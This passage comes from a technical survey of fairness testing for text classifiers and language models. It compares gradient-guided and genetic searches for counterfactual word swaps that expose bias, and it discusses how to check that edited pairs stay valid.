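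ADF has two ways to choose the replacement. The one that takes less computation compares the direction from the old word to each candidate, number by number, with the direction of the gradient of x, and picks the closest match. With this method, ADF uses both versions to choose which word to change but only x to choose its replacement, so the edit may push the pair towards the boundary between the labels without pushing the two versions apart.

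The other way adapts HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one word with another. If the word w becomes c, its numbers change by c − w. The loss then changes by about g(w) · (c − w) in x and by about g′(w) · (c − w) in x′, where the dot means multiplying position by position and adding up. The two changes differ by

|(g(w) − g′(w)) · (c − w)|

The program computes this for every unprotected word and each of its ten candidates, and looks for the largest value. This comes much closer to the stated aim, because it estimates how much each edit would change the difference between the two versions. But the absolute value is the same whether an edit widens or narrows the gap, so the program could choose an edit that shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.05. Keeping the sign and comparing it with the sign of the current gap would avoid this.

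### Multiplying the finds

Zhang and colleagues want thousands of discriminatory inputs for retraining, but the loop finds at most one per comment. They call the loop the global phase and follow it with a local phase, which makes many variants of each input the loop finds.

The local phase prefers words that hardly matter. The members of a discriminatory pair already lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and a small edit will probably leave them there. For each unprotected word, the program adds up its largest gradient values in the two versions and makes the chance of choosing the word inversely proportional to the total:

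P(w) ∝ 1 / (maxᵢ |gᵢ(w)| + maxᵢ |g′ᵢ(w)|)

A word with a total of 0.05 is therefore ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.50. The program replaces the chosen word with one of its ten neighbours, picked at random, and repeats the label check. In the example, it changed "many of the terms" to "several of the terms", and the comment remained a discriminatory input. The program makes up to 1,000 edits for each discriminatory input it finds.

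### ADF against random edits

The experiments used two collections of comments, about 127,000 from Wikipedia and 313,000 from a competition run by Jigsaw and Google. For each collection, Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, two kinds of network that process text one word at a time and retain information from earlier words. The networks had only three layers of ten units, and their accuracies were between 86% and 91%. The researchers tested each of the four networks for bias by country, ethnicity, race and religion, making 16 tests with up to 1,000 starting comments each. The baseline also replaced words with near-synonyms, but chose both the word and the replacement at random.

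Over the 16 tests, the global phase found on average 4.40 times as many discriminatory inputs as random edits did. Adding up the counts gives a fuller picture:

| Method | Discriminatory inputs | Share of comments tried |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, protected word swapped only | 692 | 5.1% of 13,616 |
| Random edits | 521 | 4.0% of the remaining 12,924 |
| ADF, cheaper version | 2,105 | 16.3% |
| ADF, HotFlip version | 4,947 | 38.3% |

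Swapping protected words in unedited comments found more cases than random editing added afterwards, so plain swaps are the better first step for a tester with little time. The guided search is still worth running next, because it found discriminatory versions of many comments that had passed the swap test. The HotFlip version found 2.35 times as many as the faster version, perhaps because it compares the two gradients when choosing the replacement, or because it considers every word in the comment instead of just one. It took 3.95 seconds per round, compared with 0.83 for the faster version.

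In the local phase, 91.7% of ADF's distinct edited comments were discriminatory inputs, compared with 82.69% for random edits, and ADF produced 2.68 times as many discriminatory inputs. Most of that difference in quantity came from ADF having more starting comments. The counts imply that each method started from the 692 unedited cases plus the ones it found in the global phase, which gave ADF 2,797 starting comments and random editing 1,213. Per starting comment, ADF produced about 884 discriminatory inputs and random editing about 793, a difference of 11%.

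The high success rate of random edits also shows that this phase is easy. Once a comment is a discriminatory input, replacing another word seldom changes that. The about 2.5 million discriminatory inputs that ADF found are close variants of fewer than 2,800 comments, so they are not evidence of 2.5 million separate problems.

Using gradients to guide edits also takes time. In the global phase of one test, computing a gradient through an LSTM took 0.454 seconds, and the rest of the edit took 0.060 seconds. ADF succeeds more often per attempt, but random editing was faster at collecting 5,000 discriminatory inputs in 10 of the 16 tests. A tester who only wants a large number of these inputs can get them about as quickly with random edits. ADF is the better choice for someone who wants discriminatory inputs from many different comments.

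### ExpGA and its genetic algorithm

A tester often has no access to gradients, and some models, such as random forests, don't provide any. In *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022) designed a search called ExpGA that uses only the model's output probabilities. They tested its text version on a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative.

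The program must first identify protected words. Fan and colleagues built a graph of word relations from ConceptNet, a public database, and added words with similar embeddings. The graph can catch words that a short list would miss. For example, if a reviewer calls a director "a master of pace", the graph links "master" to a person and so to gender, so the program can compare "male master" with "female master".

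It then chooses its seeds with SHAP, a method that scores how much each word contributed to a prediction. The program ranks the words in each review by this score and keeps the review only if a protected word ranks high enough, on the idea that swapping an influential word is more likely to change the label. For both sets of reviews, IMDB and SST, the word had to rank within about the top 20. This rule is demanding for IMDB reviews, which average 210 words, but SST reviews average about 19 words, so nearly any that contains a protected word would pass.

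The genetic algorithm then works on each seed separately:

1. **Starting population.** Make 20 variants of the review by replacing unprotected words with similar ones, and add the original.
2. **Fitness.** Score each candidate by its counterfactual gap.
3. **Selection.** Draw a new population of the same size, with each candidate's chance proportional to its fitness.
4. **Crossover.** Exchange matching stretches of text between pairs of candidates.
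5. **Mutation.** Replace each unprotected word with a similar one with a probability of 5%.
6. **Check.** Store every candidate whose label changes when the protected word changes, then return to step 2. Stop after 20 rounds.

The fitness function is

fit(x) = |Prob(x′, l) − Prob(x″, l)|

where x′ and x″ are the candidate with two opposite protected words, such as "actor" and "actress", and Prob is the probability of the label l. This is |F| again, computed directly from the outputs, with no gradient to estimate it.

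If three candidates have fitness 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, their chances in each draw are 10%, 30% and 60%, so the weakest will sometimes survive. This is useful because an edit that does little by itself may help in combination with another, and crossover can combine edits from different candidates. Crossover works only because all the candidates descend from one review and still match position by position. Each seed gets its own population because exchanging stretches of text between unrelated reviews would produce nonsense.

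Fan and colleagues ran ExpGA on 1,000 reviews from each set, against a small convolutional network (CNN) and a logistic regression. The success rate is the share of tested candidates that turned out to be discriminatory inputs:

| Reviews and protected attribute | CNN: success rate | CNN: seconds per find | Logistic regression: success rate | Logistic regression: seconds per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
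| IMDB, gender | 5.60% | 16.4 | 1.66% | 13.3 |
| IMDB, country | 1.46% | 118.8 | 1.49% | 46.8 |
| SST, gender | 2.29% | 14.6 | 5.65% | 2.4 |
| SST, country | 5.40% | 4.8 | 4.74% | 4.9 |

On tables of personal data, the same method succeeded about 49% of the time and needed less than 0.2 seconds per find. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the available edits. In a table, the program can turn a teacher into a lawyer or 36 working hours into 40, and the row still describes a possible person. In a review, it can use only near-synonyms, because other words would break the grammar or change the meaning. Longer texts also take more time, which fits the slower searches on IMDB. Another reason may be that one protected word among 210 has little effect on the output to begin with.

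The genetic algorithm clearly helped on tables. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with random exploration but chose seeds the same way, no success rate exceeded 6%. This comparison is for tables, so it's less certain how much the algorithm helps on text. Success rates on text are below 6% even with the algorithm.

### MT-NLP, the less guided predecessor

The text experiments compared ExpGA only with MT-NLP, which Ma, Wang and Liu (2020) introduced in *Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models*. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output the tester doesn't know. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks whether the outputs match the prediction. In fairness testing, the prediction is that swapping a protected word won't change the output.

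According to Fan and colleagues, MT-NLP finds protected words with a knowledge graph, alters the sentence in one of two fixed ways, and checks every altered sentence for a change of label. It doesn't use the size of the gap to decide what to try next. Ma and colleagues still used it to find thousands of discriminatory inputs for popular commercial models. A year later, Zhang and colleagues left MT-NLP out of their comparison, saying that all existing fairness testers were made for tabular data.

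Fan and colleagues report that ExpGA was at least twice as effective as MT-NLP and five times as efficient. On IMDB reviews with gender as the protected attribute, ExpGA's success rates were 5.60% for the CNN and 1.66% for logistic regression, against 0.64% and 0.76% for MT-NLP. But MT-NLP's code was not available, so its figures come from the paper that introduced it. The two programs ran on separately trained models and probably on different computers, which makes the speed comparison especially weak. These differences are unlikely to explain why ExpGA's success rate was nearly nine times as high on the CNN, but they might explain why it was about twice as high on logistic regression. In the logistic regression test, ExpGA found slightly fewer discriminatory inputs in total, 1,292 against 1,322, because MT-NLP tried more than twice as many candidates.

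### Access, cost and blind spots

ADF's 91.7% and ExpGA's 5.60% can't be compared directly. ADF's figure comes from the local phase, in which every text starts as a discriminatory input and only has to remain one. ADF also counts a comment if any of up to 159 other country names changes the label, while ExpGA compares a single pair, so ADF has more chances to find a changed label even if the classifier is equally biased. As far as their published results show, nobody has run the two on the same text classifier under the same rules. Fan and colleagues did compare them on tabular data, where ExpGA found more discriminatory inputs in an hour than ADF in all six tests.

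ADF needs white-box access, while ExpGA also suits an outside auditor whose interface returns probabilities. Neither program gets much guidance from labels alone.

ADF computes two gradients per round and then runs the model once for every alternative protected word, which takes a lot of computation for a list of 160 countries. ExpGA doesn't need gradients, but it scores 21 candidates in each of 20 rounds, each in two versions, for a total of about 840 runs per seed, not counting the runs SHAP needs to explain the original prediction. This is trivial on a small classifier, but with a commercial model that charges for each request, the bill would be noticeable for thousands of long documents.

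ADF can miss cases because it follows one candidate at a time. If two edits widen the gap only in combination, neither may look promising alone. Its gradient also describes only very small changes, and swapping a word is a larger one, so the estimated effect can be too high or too low. The HotFlip version considers more edits but relies on the same kind of estimate.

ExpGA checks the real outputs and can combine edits, but its filter may discard good seeds. A protected word can have little influence on the prediction for the original review but a large influence after a few edits. The invented staff-review sentence from the opening section started with a gap of only 0.02, so a filter that ranks words by influence could well have rejected it, even though edits raised the gap to 0.29. ExpGA is also limited by using a single pair of protected words, especially for countries, which have no natural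 opposites. A model that treats British and American subjects alike but Pakistani ones differently would pass a test that compares only British with American.

Both programs depend on their lists of protected words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every form in which gender or race may appear, and that "black" and "white" often refer to colours rather than race.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

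The text experiments with ADF and ExpGA used classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Their success rates can't be assumed to hold for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's chatbots, especially those with billions of parameters. Recent testers do work with transformers, but most of them no longer search for inputs as ADF and ExpGA did. They swap protected words in many existing texts and leave the other words unchanged.

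*HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind. It uses a dictionary of word pairs to change one or two protected attributes at once, such as race and gender, and rejects a changed text if its grammatical structure no longer matches the original. The tests covered 18 models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and several versions of BERT, on film reviews and four kinds of legal document. When HInter changed two attributes, 14.61% of the resulting texts produced a different output than the original text did.

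The rates behind this average differ widely between tasks. On film reviews, where GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had F1 scores of about 93%, the swap changed the label for only 7.12% and 3.52% of texts. On European Union laws, which the models tagged with topics from a list of 100, the rates were 91.00% and 89.62%. But the models were poor at this task, with F1 scores of 30.6% and 20.7%, and any change in the set of tags counted as bias. A model that mostly gets the tags wrong may change them after any edit, whatever group the text mentions. Swapping two neutral words as a control would help separate bias from general instability. The film-review rates are more reliable evidence that large models can fail a plain swap test.

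Souani and colleagues also found that 16.62% of the two-attribute cases were hidden, meaning that neither swap changed the output by itself. In one review, GPT-3.5's label stayed negative when "British" was replaced with "Pakistani" or "people" with "trans women", but making both changes turned it positive. Two ordinary gaps can add up to this effect without the model reacting specially to the combination. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.58 probability of being positive, and one swap lowers this by 0.05 and the other by 0.04. With a threshold of 0.50, either swap alone leaves the label positive, but both together lower the probability to 0.49 and turn the label negative. Recording the gaps, rather than only the labels, would show a tester the bias in each single swap.

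Another problem with plain swapping is that most pairs reveal no bias. Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, used HInter to turn 16,969 sentences of financial news into 125,161 pairs, then asked five models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral. Two of the models, FinMA and FinGPT, are seven-billion-parameter language models built on Llama 2, and the researchers restricted their answers to the three labels, as in the mortgage study. Changing one attribute altered the label in 0.58% to 6.05% of pairs, depending on the model.

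Their remedy again uses the bias score as a search objective, but to select pairs rather than edit them. They first ran all the pairs through DistilRoBERTa, a much smaller model, and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between its probabilities for the two sentences in each pair. This distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they are as different as possible. They then tested FinMA on the pairs in descending order of distance. The top 20% of pairs contained 73% of FinMA's label changes, while a random 20% would contain about 20%.

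This result is useful because a gap in a small model can guide a search in a large one. The tester needs only the large model's labels, not its gradients or probabilities. However, 73% is the best result that Hadj Kacem and colleagues report, and the remaining 27% of FinMA's cases were spread over the other four-fifths of the pairs. A bias that only the large model has would tend to be among those pairs. The study also reports identical bias rates for DistilRoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 in every category. This is odd for two different models and worth checking before anyone relies on the finding that small models share most of their cases. Some swaps in the dictionary, such as "CEO" for "Assistant", also change a person's job rather than their group.

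All these tests treat the language model as a classifier, but it normally answers in free text. For this reason, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* that earlier fairness testers, including one that estimates gradients from a model's outputs, do not transfer directly to large language models. A test can instead compare a property of the answers. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) swaps a sensitive attribute in the prompt and uses fine-tuned BERT models to check whether the two answers have the same sentiment. This again gives the tester a number, but the number depends on a second model. If the answers repeat the protected word and the sentiment model reacts to it, the test will wrongly attribute the sentiment model's bias to the language model.

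Salimian and colleagues instead judge whether each answer is biased. They took 385 questions that compare two groups and rewrote them in six fixed ways, which raised the number of biased answers by 5% to 26%, depending on the model. Two of the rewrites are close to word swapping. One reverses the order of the groups, so that "White people or Pacific Islanders" becomes "Pacific Islanders or White people". The other reverses the wording of the attribute. Asked whether Christians or atheists "do drugs", an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model declined to choose, but asked which of them "don't avoid drug use", it answered "Christians". As in ADF, the protected words stayed the same and a change elsewhere in the question brought out the bias. However, the researchers wrote the rewrites in advance, and no score guided the program from one to the next.

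An older experiment gives some idea of how much a search over the unprotected words might raise a bias score. Briegel and Chen, in *Adjectives Can Reveal Gender Biases Within NLP Models*, tested GPT-3.5 on 395 pairs of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two workers. Their bias score is the model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job minus its accuracy when it doesn't. The score was 28.6 for the original sentences. Describing one worker as "dry" and the other as "bubbly" raised it to 42.8, while describing one of them as "political" lowered it to 22.0. Of the 15 additions they tried, nine raised the score significantly and three lowered it. The range of results suggests that a search over thousands of adjectives would find larger gaps. However, the adjectives carry gender associations of their own, so a higher score partly measures the model's response to them.

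A tester who averages results can also miss bias that a search would find. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing only the name on a résumé changes the scores that language models give it, but in no consistent direction. An average of F over many résumés could then be close to zero even though individual applicants gain or lose from their names. Averaging |F|, or searching for the résumés where it is largest, would reveal this bias. Both methods would also pick up random variation if the model scores the same résumé differently on different runs, so the tester needs to measure that variation first.

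Some testers now use a language model to edit the prompts. In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026), one model rewrites a prompt after reading the previous answer, for example by making it more specific or asking for causes. It has up to four attempts, and the program keeps the prompt if an answer counts as unsafe. This method can produce sentences that no series of synonym swaps would. But a verdict of safe or unsafe, like a bare label, doesn't show whether an attempt came closer to an unsafe answer, so the rewriting model has to judge that from the answer's text.

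## Checking that label and meaning survive

An ordinary attack on a text classifier succeeds only if the edited text keeps the original's meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a paper on attacking language models used as classifiers, includes this requirement in its definition of an adversarial example. A bias search instead requires, at minimum, that the same answer be right for both members of a counterfactual pair. The edited sentence may also have to keep the seed's meaning, depending on how the searcher will use it.

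Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose a classifier marks statements about US law as true or false, and the tester swaps "men" for "women":

| Seed sentence | Edited sentence | Same meaning as the seed? | Same answer for men and women? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men can vote for president at 18 | Men can vote for president at 16 | No | Yes, false for both |
| The military draft applies to men | The military draft covers men | Yes | No, true for men only |

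If the classifier gives the edited voting sentence a 10% chance of being true for men and 40% for women, the gap of 0.30 is evidence of bias, even though the edit turned a true statement into a false one. For the draft sentence, an accurate classifier should produce a gap close to 1. A program that compared each edit only with its seed would reject the voting pair, which is a fair test, and keep the draft pair, which is not. The draft pair was flawed before the search began, and the flaw remains after any edit that preserves the seed's meaning.

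How closely an edited sentence must keep the seed's meaning depends on its use. A developer who copies the seed's label onto the edited sentence for retraining needs that label to still be correct. Otherwise, the model will learn false claims, such as that 16-year-olds can vote for president. An auditor who says that a model is biased on real comments needs the edited comments to resemble what people write, which is a looser requirement than identical meaning.

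ADF, the gradient-guided search, also relies on the label while it runs, because it uses gradients of the classifier's error against the seed's label. If an edit reverses the correct answer, those gradients are based on the wrong label and may misdirect the search, though any gap it finds is still real.

### What counts as the label

Human raters decide whether a comment is toxic, which in the data that Garg and colleagues used means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Their verdict can depend on which group the comment mentions, so swapping the group may change the correct label. This seems less likely with film reviews. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) names sentiment analysis as a task in which group words play no special role, though Garg and colleagues expect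 the correct labels to differ for some pairs there too.

A masked pronoun has no correct answer when the sentence leaves the gender open. An edit has to keep the gender open, which is why Ye and colleagues dropped sentences with a second indicator of sex.

Loan and job decisions about invented applicants have no known correct answers either. The tester assumes only that two applicants who differ in nothing but age, gender or race should get the same decision. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this is a value judgement, and that such a test should state its values explicitly. DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decision questions, applies the same assumption to approving loans and to going on dates, though it is far less convincing for dates.

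For some questions, the correct answer names nobody. One question in BBQ, a set that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, describes a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair entering a lawyer's office, then asks who was unable to understand the discussion. The only supported answer is "Not enough info", and a model that picks the man in the wheelchair is relying on a stereotype. But if an edit added that this man had left his hearing aid at home, picking him would be reasonable.

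Rewording the question can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues gave this item a definite answer by asking which of the two assumptions would be more harmful. They count the assumption about the man in the wheelchair as more harmful because it matches a stereotype, so a model that treats the two men alike now gets the question wrong.

### Limits on edits and lists of similar words

The simplest check is to limit how many words a program may change. Zhang and colleagues counted ADF's changes afterwards. On one network trained on Wikipedia comments, ADF's discriminatory inputs differed from the original comments by 3.13 tokens on average, 13.55% fewer than with random edits. Comments in that collection average 81 words, so most of the text stayed the same.

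Making few changes to a text keeps it recognisable but doesn't guarantee that it keeps its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", which changes the meaning of Shakespeare's line by changing one word. It also gives a version full of misspellings, which changes many more characters but is still readable.

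Most searches therefore restrict the replacement words too, usually to those with the most similar embeddings. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings whether or not they mean the same thing, so the candidates often include opposites and members of the same category as well as synonyms. This is how ADF replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies". Only two of its ten candidates, "Jewish" and "Jew", were forms of the same word. The edit passed the similarity filter, but it turned a comment about racist terms for Jews into one about racist terms for Roma.

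This find still has some value. The counterfactual pair swaps "African", elsewhere in the comment, for another ethnic word. Both versions object to racism in the same way, so they seem to deserve the same label. But many Roma consider "Gypsies" offensive, so raters might not give the edited comment the seed's label. It is also harder to tell what the classifier reacted to, because the program replaced one group to expose a difference between two others.

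The program could make this edit because the test protected only ethnic words, and "Jews" evidently wasn't on that list. A simple fix would be to stop the search from inserting or replacing protected words from any category, not just the one being tested.

TextFooler and a well-known genetic attack use better word lists, based on embeddings that researchers adjusted to move synonyms together and opposites apart. These lists still produce errors when a word has several senses. In an example from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the genetic attack replaced "grease" with "lubrication" in a phrase about a high school production of the musical.

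### Similarity of whole sentences

A program can also compare whole texts by using a sentence encoder to turn each one into a list of numbers. It rejects an edit if the cosine similarity between the edited text's list and the seed's falls below a threshold. Encoders approximate human judgement fairly well on ordinary sentences. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation with human similarity scores of 0.782 for the encoder in TextFooler and 0.865 for a version of BERT fine-tuned for the purpose.

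Zhang and colleagues also used this measure on ADF, again after the search and not as a filter. For the race category on the same Wikipedia network, the average similarity to the seed was 0.914 for the version of ADF that needs less computation and 0.897 for the HotFlip version. They also measured the distance between the word embeddings, the share of words in common and the overlap of short word sequences. ADF's inputs were closer to their seeds than randomly edited inputs were on every measure, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the inputs are valid.

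It answers only half of that question, because all the measures compare an edited comment with its seed and none tests whether the two members of the pair deserve the same label. The "Gypsies" edit changes a single word, so it would score better than average on the number of changes.

A similarity of 0.91 may be low even as a check on the seed's meaning. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits preserved meaning, people generally agreed only with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and possibly different encoders. Changing one word in a long comment also probably has little effect on the similarity score, even when the change reverses the comment's point.

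### Fluency and banned words

A fluency check uses a language model to test whether the edited sentence is natural English. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues build this into their choice of replacement words. Their program hides one word, predicts it with a masked language model, and keeps at most the top 20 candidates. A candidate's raw score must also be within 3 of the best one, so its probability under the model must be at least about a twentieth of the best candidate's.

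A fluency check removes most nonsense, but a word can fit the sentence and mean the opposite of the original. BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT, changed "a bad high school production" to "a great high school production". The negative review now reads as praise, and a fluency check would not catch the change.

Grammar checkers are even weaker. LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, found more errors in the edited text than in the original for half of TextFooler's edits, including "a grates, lanky flick". It can reject ungrammatical edits like that one, but it would accept the winter's day because the phrase is grammatical.

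A model's fluency scores depend on its training text, so it may rate a sentence about a female nurse as more natural than the same sentence about a male one. If the program requires high fluency from both members of a pair, it will tend to discard pairs in which one version goes against a stereotype, and some of these may have the largest gaps.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ban the addition of gendered words, which would exclude "mother" in the earlier worked example. This ban protects the pair, whereas similarity and edit limits protect only the link to the seed. But the ban relies on a list, so it misses words such as "pregnant" that imply a gender without naming one, and it does not help with religion or nationality.

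### Swaps that are not neutral

None of these checks deals with a swap that rightly changes the answer. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Insults like "That's so gay" are one type, and Wang and colleagues give several others. A synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Reform Jews but not to Presbyterians. Under US law, a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it might have to accept a hijab. A lawyer can look up the answers to these questions, but deciding whether it is worse to call a Muslim a terrorist than to call a girl one requires a view about harm, which the tester has to state and others may dispute.

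Fairness tests mostly ignore such cases. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as undesirable. Newer tools often make the same assumption. *GenFair* (2025), a generator of fairness tests, defines its counterfactual test as replacing a sensitive attribute with a "different but comparable" one and leaving everything else the same. The difficulty is deciding whether the two attributes are comparable in a given sentence.

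Garg and colleagues work around the problem by concentrating on comments that raters have labelled non-toxic. Suppose a sentence is insulting about one group out of 50 and harmless about the rest. All 49 swaps from the insulting version change the correct label, but only one of the 49 swaps from a harmless version does. They admit that the rule has gaps. For example, a harmless comment about "black power" changes meaning when the swap produces "white power".

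This rule works reasonably well for an average over all swaps, because one bad pair in 49 has little effect. It is much less safe in a search like ADF, which picks the swap that shifts the output most. For a good toxicity classifier, that will be the one bad pair. A perfectly fair and accurate classifier would have a gap of zero on every neutral pair and large gaps on the asymmetric ones, so a search for large gaps would return only false alarms. Checking the pairs therefore matters more as the model improves.

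The mistake also harms training. Garg and colleagues trained a classifier to give similar scores across swaps, and it missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers reviewed these and judged that 27, about a third, had asymmetric counterfactuals. Those comments were toxic because of the group they named, which the classifier had learned to ignore.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to filter out such pairs automatically. Their example is a hateful post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves it hateful, but replacing it with "women" makes it nonsense. Their program has 77 group words and uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to compute how probable each version of a post is. It keeps a swap only if

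P(x) ≤ P(x′)

where x is the original post and x′ is the post after the swap. If a post attacks a group with a stereotype specific to that group, most swaps should make it less probable, and the program discards them.

The evidence for the filter is mixed. In about 2 million posts from the social network Gab, the original group word was the most probable of the 77 in 2.9% of cases. Three members of the research team chose the missing word from four options in a sample of these posts and were right 74.88% of the time, so the posts do seem to be about particular groups. But when they chose which of two swaps better preserved the post, their choices matched GPT-2's only 63.07% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

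The filter did help in training. A hate-speech classifier trained to equalise its scores only within pairs that passed the filter had an F1 score of 73.31 on Gab posts, the same as without equalising. Equalising scores for every swap in non-hateful posts, as in Garg and colleagues' approach, lowered the F1 score to 70.02.

The rule is also inconsistent because if x′ is more probable than x, the program accepts a swap from x to x′ but rejects the swap back. Whether two sentences deserve the same answer can't depend on which was written first. A word such as "women" may also make a sentence more probable just because the word is common. And because GPT-2's stereotypes determine which pairs survive, the filter can remove sentences in which a biased classifier wrongly relies on the same stereotypes.

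### Human judges and language-model judges

People can assess both the pair and the link to the seed, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. Many studies ask how "similar" two texts are. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even when they mean different things. So they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, although both attacks are designed to preserve meaning.

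For a counterfactual pair, it is better to have different people label the two versions, with each person seeing only one. Someone who sees both may give them the same label just to appear fair.

Human review is too slow for thousands of candidates, so recent work uses language models instead. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) search for rewordings of a question that make a model depart from the documents it has to rely on. Their language-model judge accepts a rewording only if each version entails the other, meaning that neither adds nor drops anything. "The engineer will join in May" entails "The engineer will join", but not the reverse, so the judge should reject a rewording that adds the month.

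In one of their attacks, a language model rewrites the question repeatedly to raise this reward:

R = S_hall − λ(1 − S_eq)

S_hall measures how badly the answer departs from the documents. S_eq is 1 if the judge accepts the rewording and 0 otherwise, and λ is large enough to make any rejected rewording a poor choice. A bias search could use the same formula with a bias score in place of S_hall.

It would need a different judge for the pair, though. "The actor was superb" does not entail "The actress was superb", so a test of mutual entailment would reject every counterfactual pair. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), an economics paper, uses a more suitable design. A language model rewrites transcripts of company calls in a different tone, and a second instance of the same model scores both versions on qualities such as confidence and sentiment and flags invented figures.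 This checks that the intended quality changed and the facts did not. But because the same model writes and judges, the judge may miss errors that the writer tends to make.

Even this design doesn't settle whether the two versions deserve the same answer, and language models are not very good at that question. Wang and colleagues measure the ability with 1,000 questions per benchmark in which the groups should get different answers and 1,000 in which they should not:

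DiffAware = correct distinctions / all questions that call for one

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was due)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 400 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly singles out a group in 100 of the second 1,000. Its DiffAware is 0.40 and its CtxtAware is 0.80. If it were used to judge counterfactual pairs, it would probably accept many asymmetric ones.

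Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They have the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, and then answer the question. This method gave a higher DiffAware than four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

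A bias search needs the first of these steps to check a pair, but the same study found that the preference for equal treatment sometimes affects that step instead of disappearing. A tester should therefore measure such a judge's accuracy on cases with known answers, such as the benchmark questions from Wang and colleagues, before using it.

A judge that does well on ordinary pairs may do worse on pairs produced by a search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges of harmful output with human labels and found that, on text from adversarial tests, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average and overstated how often attacks succeed. Judging harm is a different task from checking label and meaning, but here too, a search that keeps whatever a judge accepts will tend to collect that judge's mistakes.

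### Stricter checks and fewer finds

Morris and colleagues measured in 2020 how much a search loses when its checks become strict. They kept TextFooler's search procedure, raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences, and added the grammar checker. The target was BERT, fine-tuned on three sets of reviews:

| Reviews | Attack success, original checks | Attack success, strict checks | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
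|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Success fell by 80 and 87 points on two further data sets, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The original attack produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 training sentences, and the strict one produced 825.

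The word-similarity check made the most difference. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence check raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. Changing the search procedure mattered much less. Replacing TextFooler's procedure with a genetic algorithm raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0% under the loose checks and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones.

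Two bias searches are comparable only if they use the same checks, because a search that accepts worse edits can report many more successes. ADF's experiments always allow ten candidates per word, so they don't show how many of its successes would remain with a stricter list.

One advantage of a bias search is that it often doesn't have to preserve the seed's meaning. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues dropped that requirement when they searched for sentences where swapping one synonym for another changes the predicted sentiment. Against a transformer trained to resist word swaps, their beam search succeeded for 96.2% of sentences, while the genetic attack, which has to preserve the seed's meaning, succeeded for 56.0%. However, human raters gave both sentences in a pair the same sentiment for 85% of the original pairs but only 71% of the edited ones. Testers therefore have less reason to assume that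 a swap that was neutral in the seed is still neutral as the search moves further from it.

Sharma and colleagues use two levels of checks because strict checks require a lot of computation. Attacks that generate thousands of candidates use a fast similarity threshold during the search, and the language-model judge examines only the final results. This saves a great deal of computation, but much of the search may go toward candidates that the judge later rejects.

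How strict the check should be depends on how much harm a bad pair does. Suppose 1,000 pairs pass a loose check and 60% of them are fair comparisons, while 150 pass a strict check and 95% are fair. The loose check produces 600 good pairs and the strict one about 143. A developer who can have people review all 1,000 should prefer the loose check. Without that review, the developer would train the model on 400 bad pairs, which may teach it to ignore differences that matter, and an auditor who published the list would be wrong about 40% of the findings.

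## How these inputs differ from typo and paraphrase attacks

Bias searches reuse most of the methods of older attacks, which misspell words, replace them with synonyms or rearrange sentences until a model answers wrongly. Most of the differences come from the objective, and the ADF experiments directly measure the effect of changing it.

### Three older attacks

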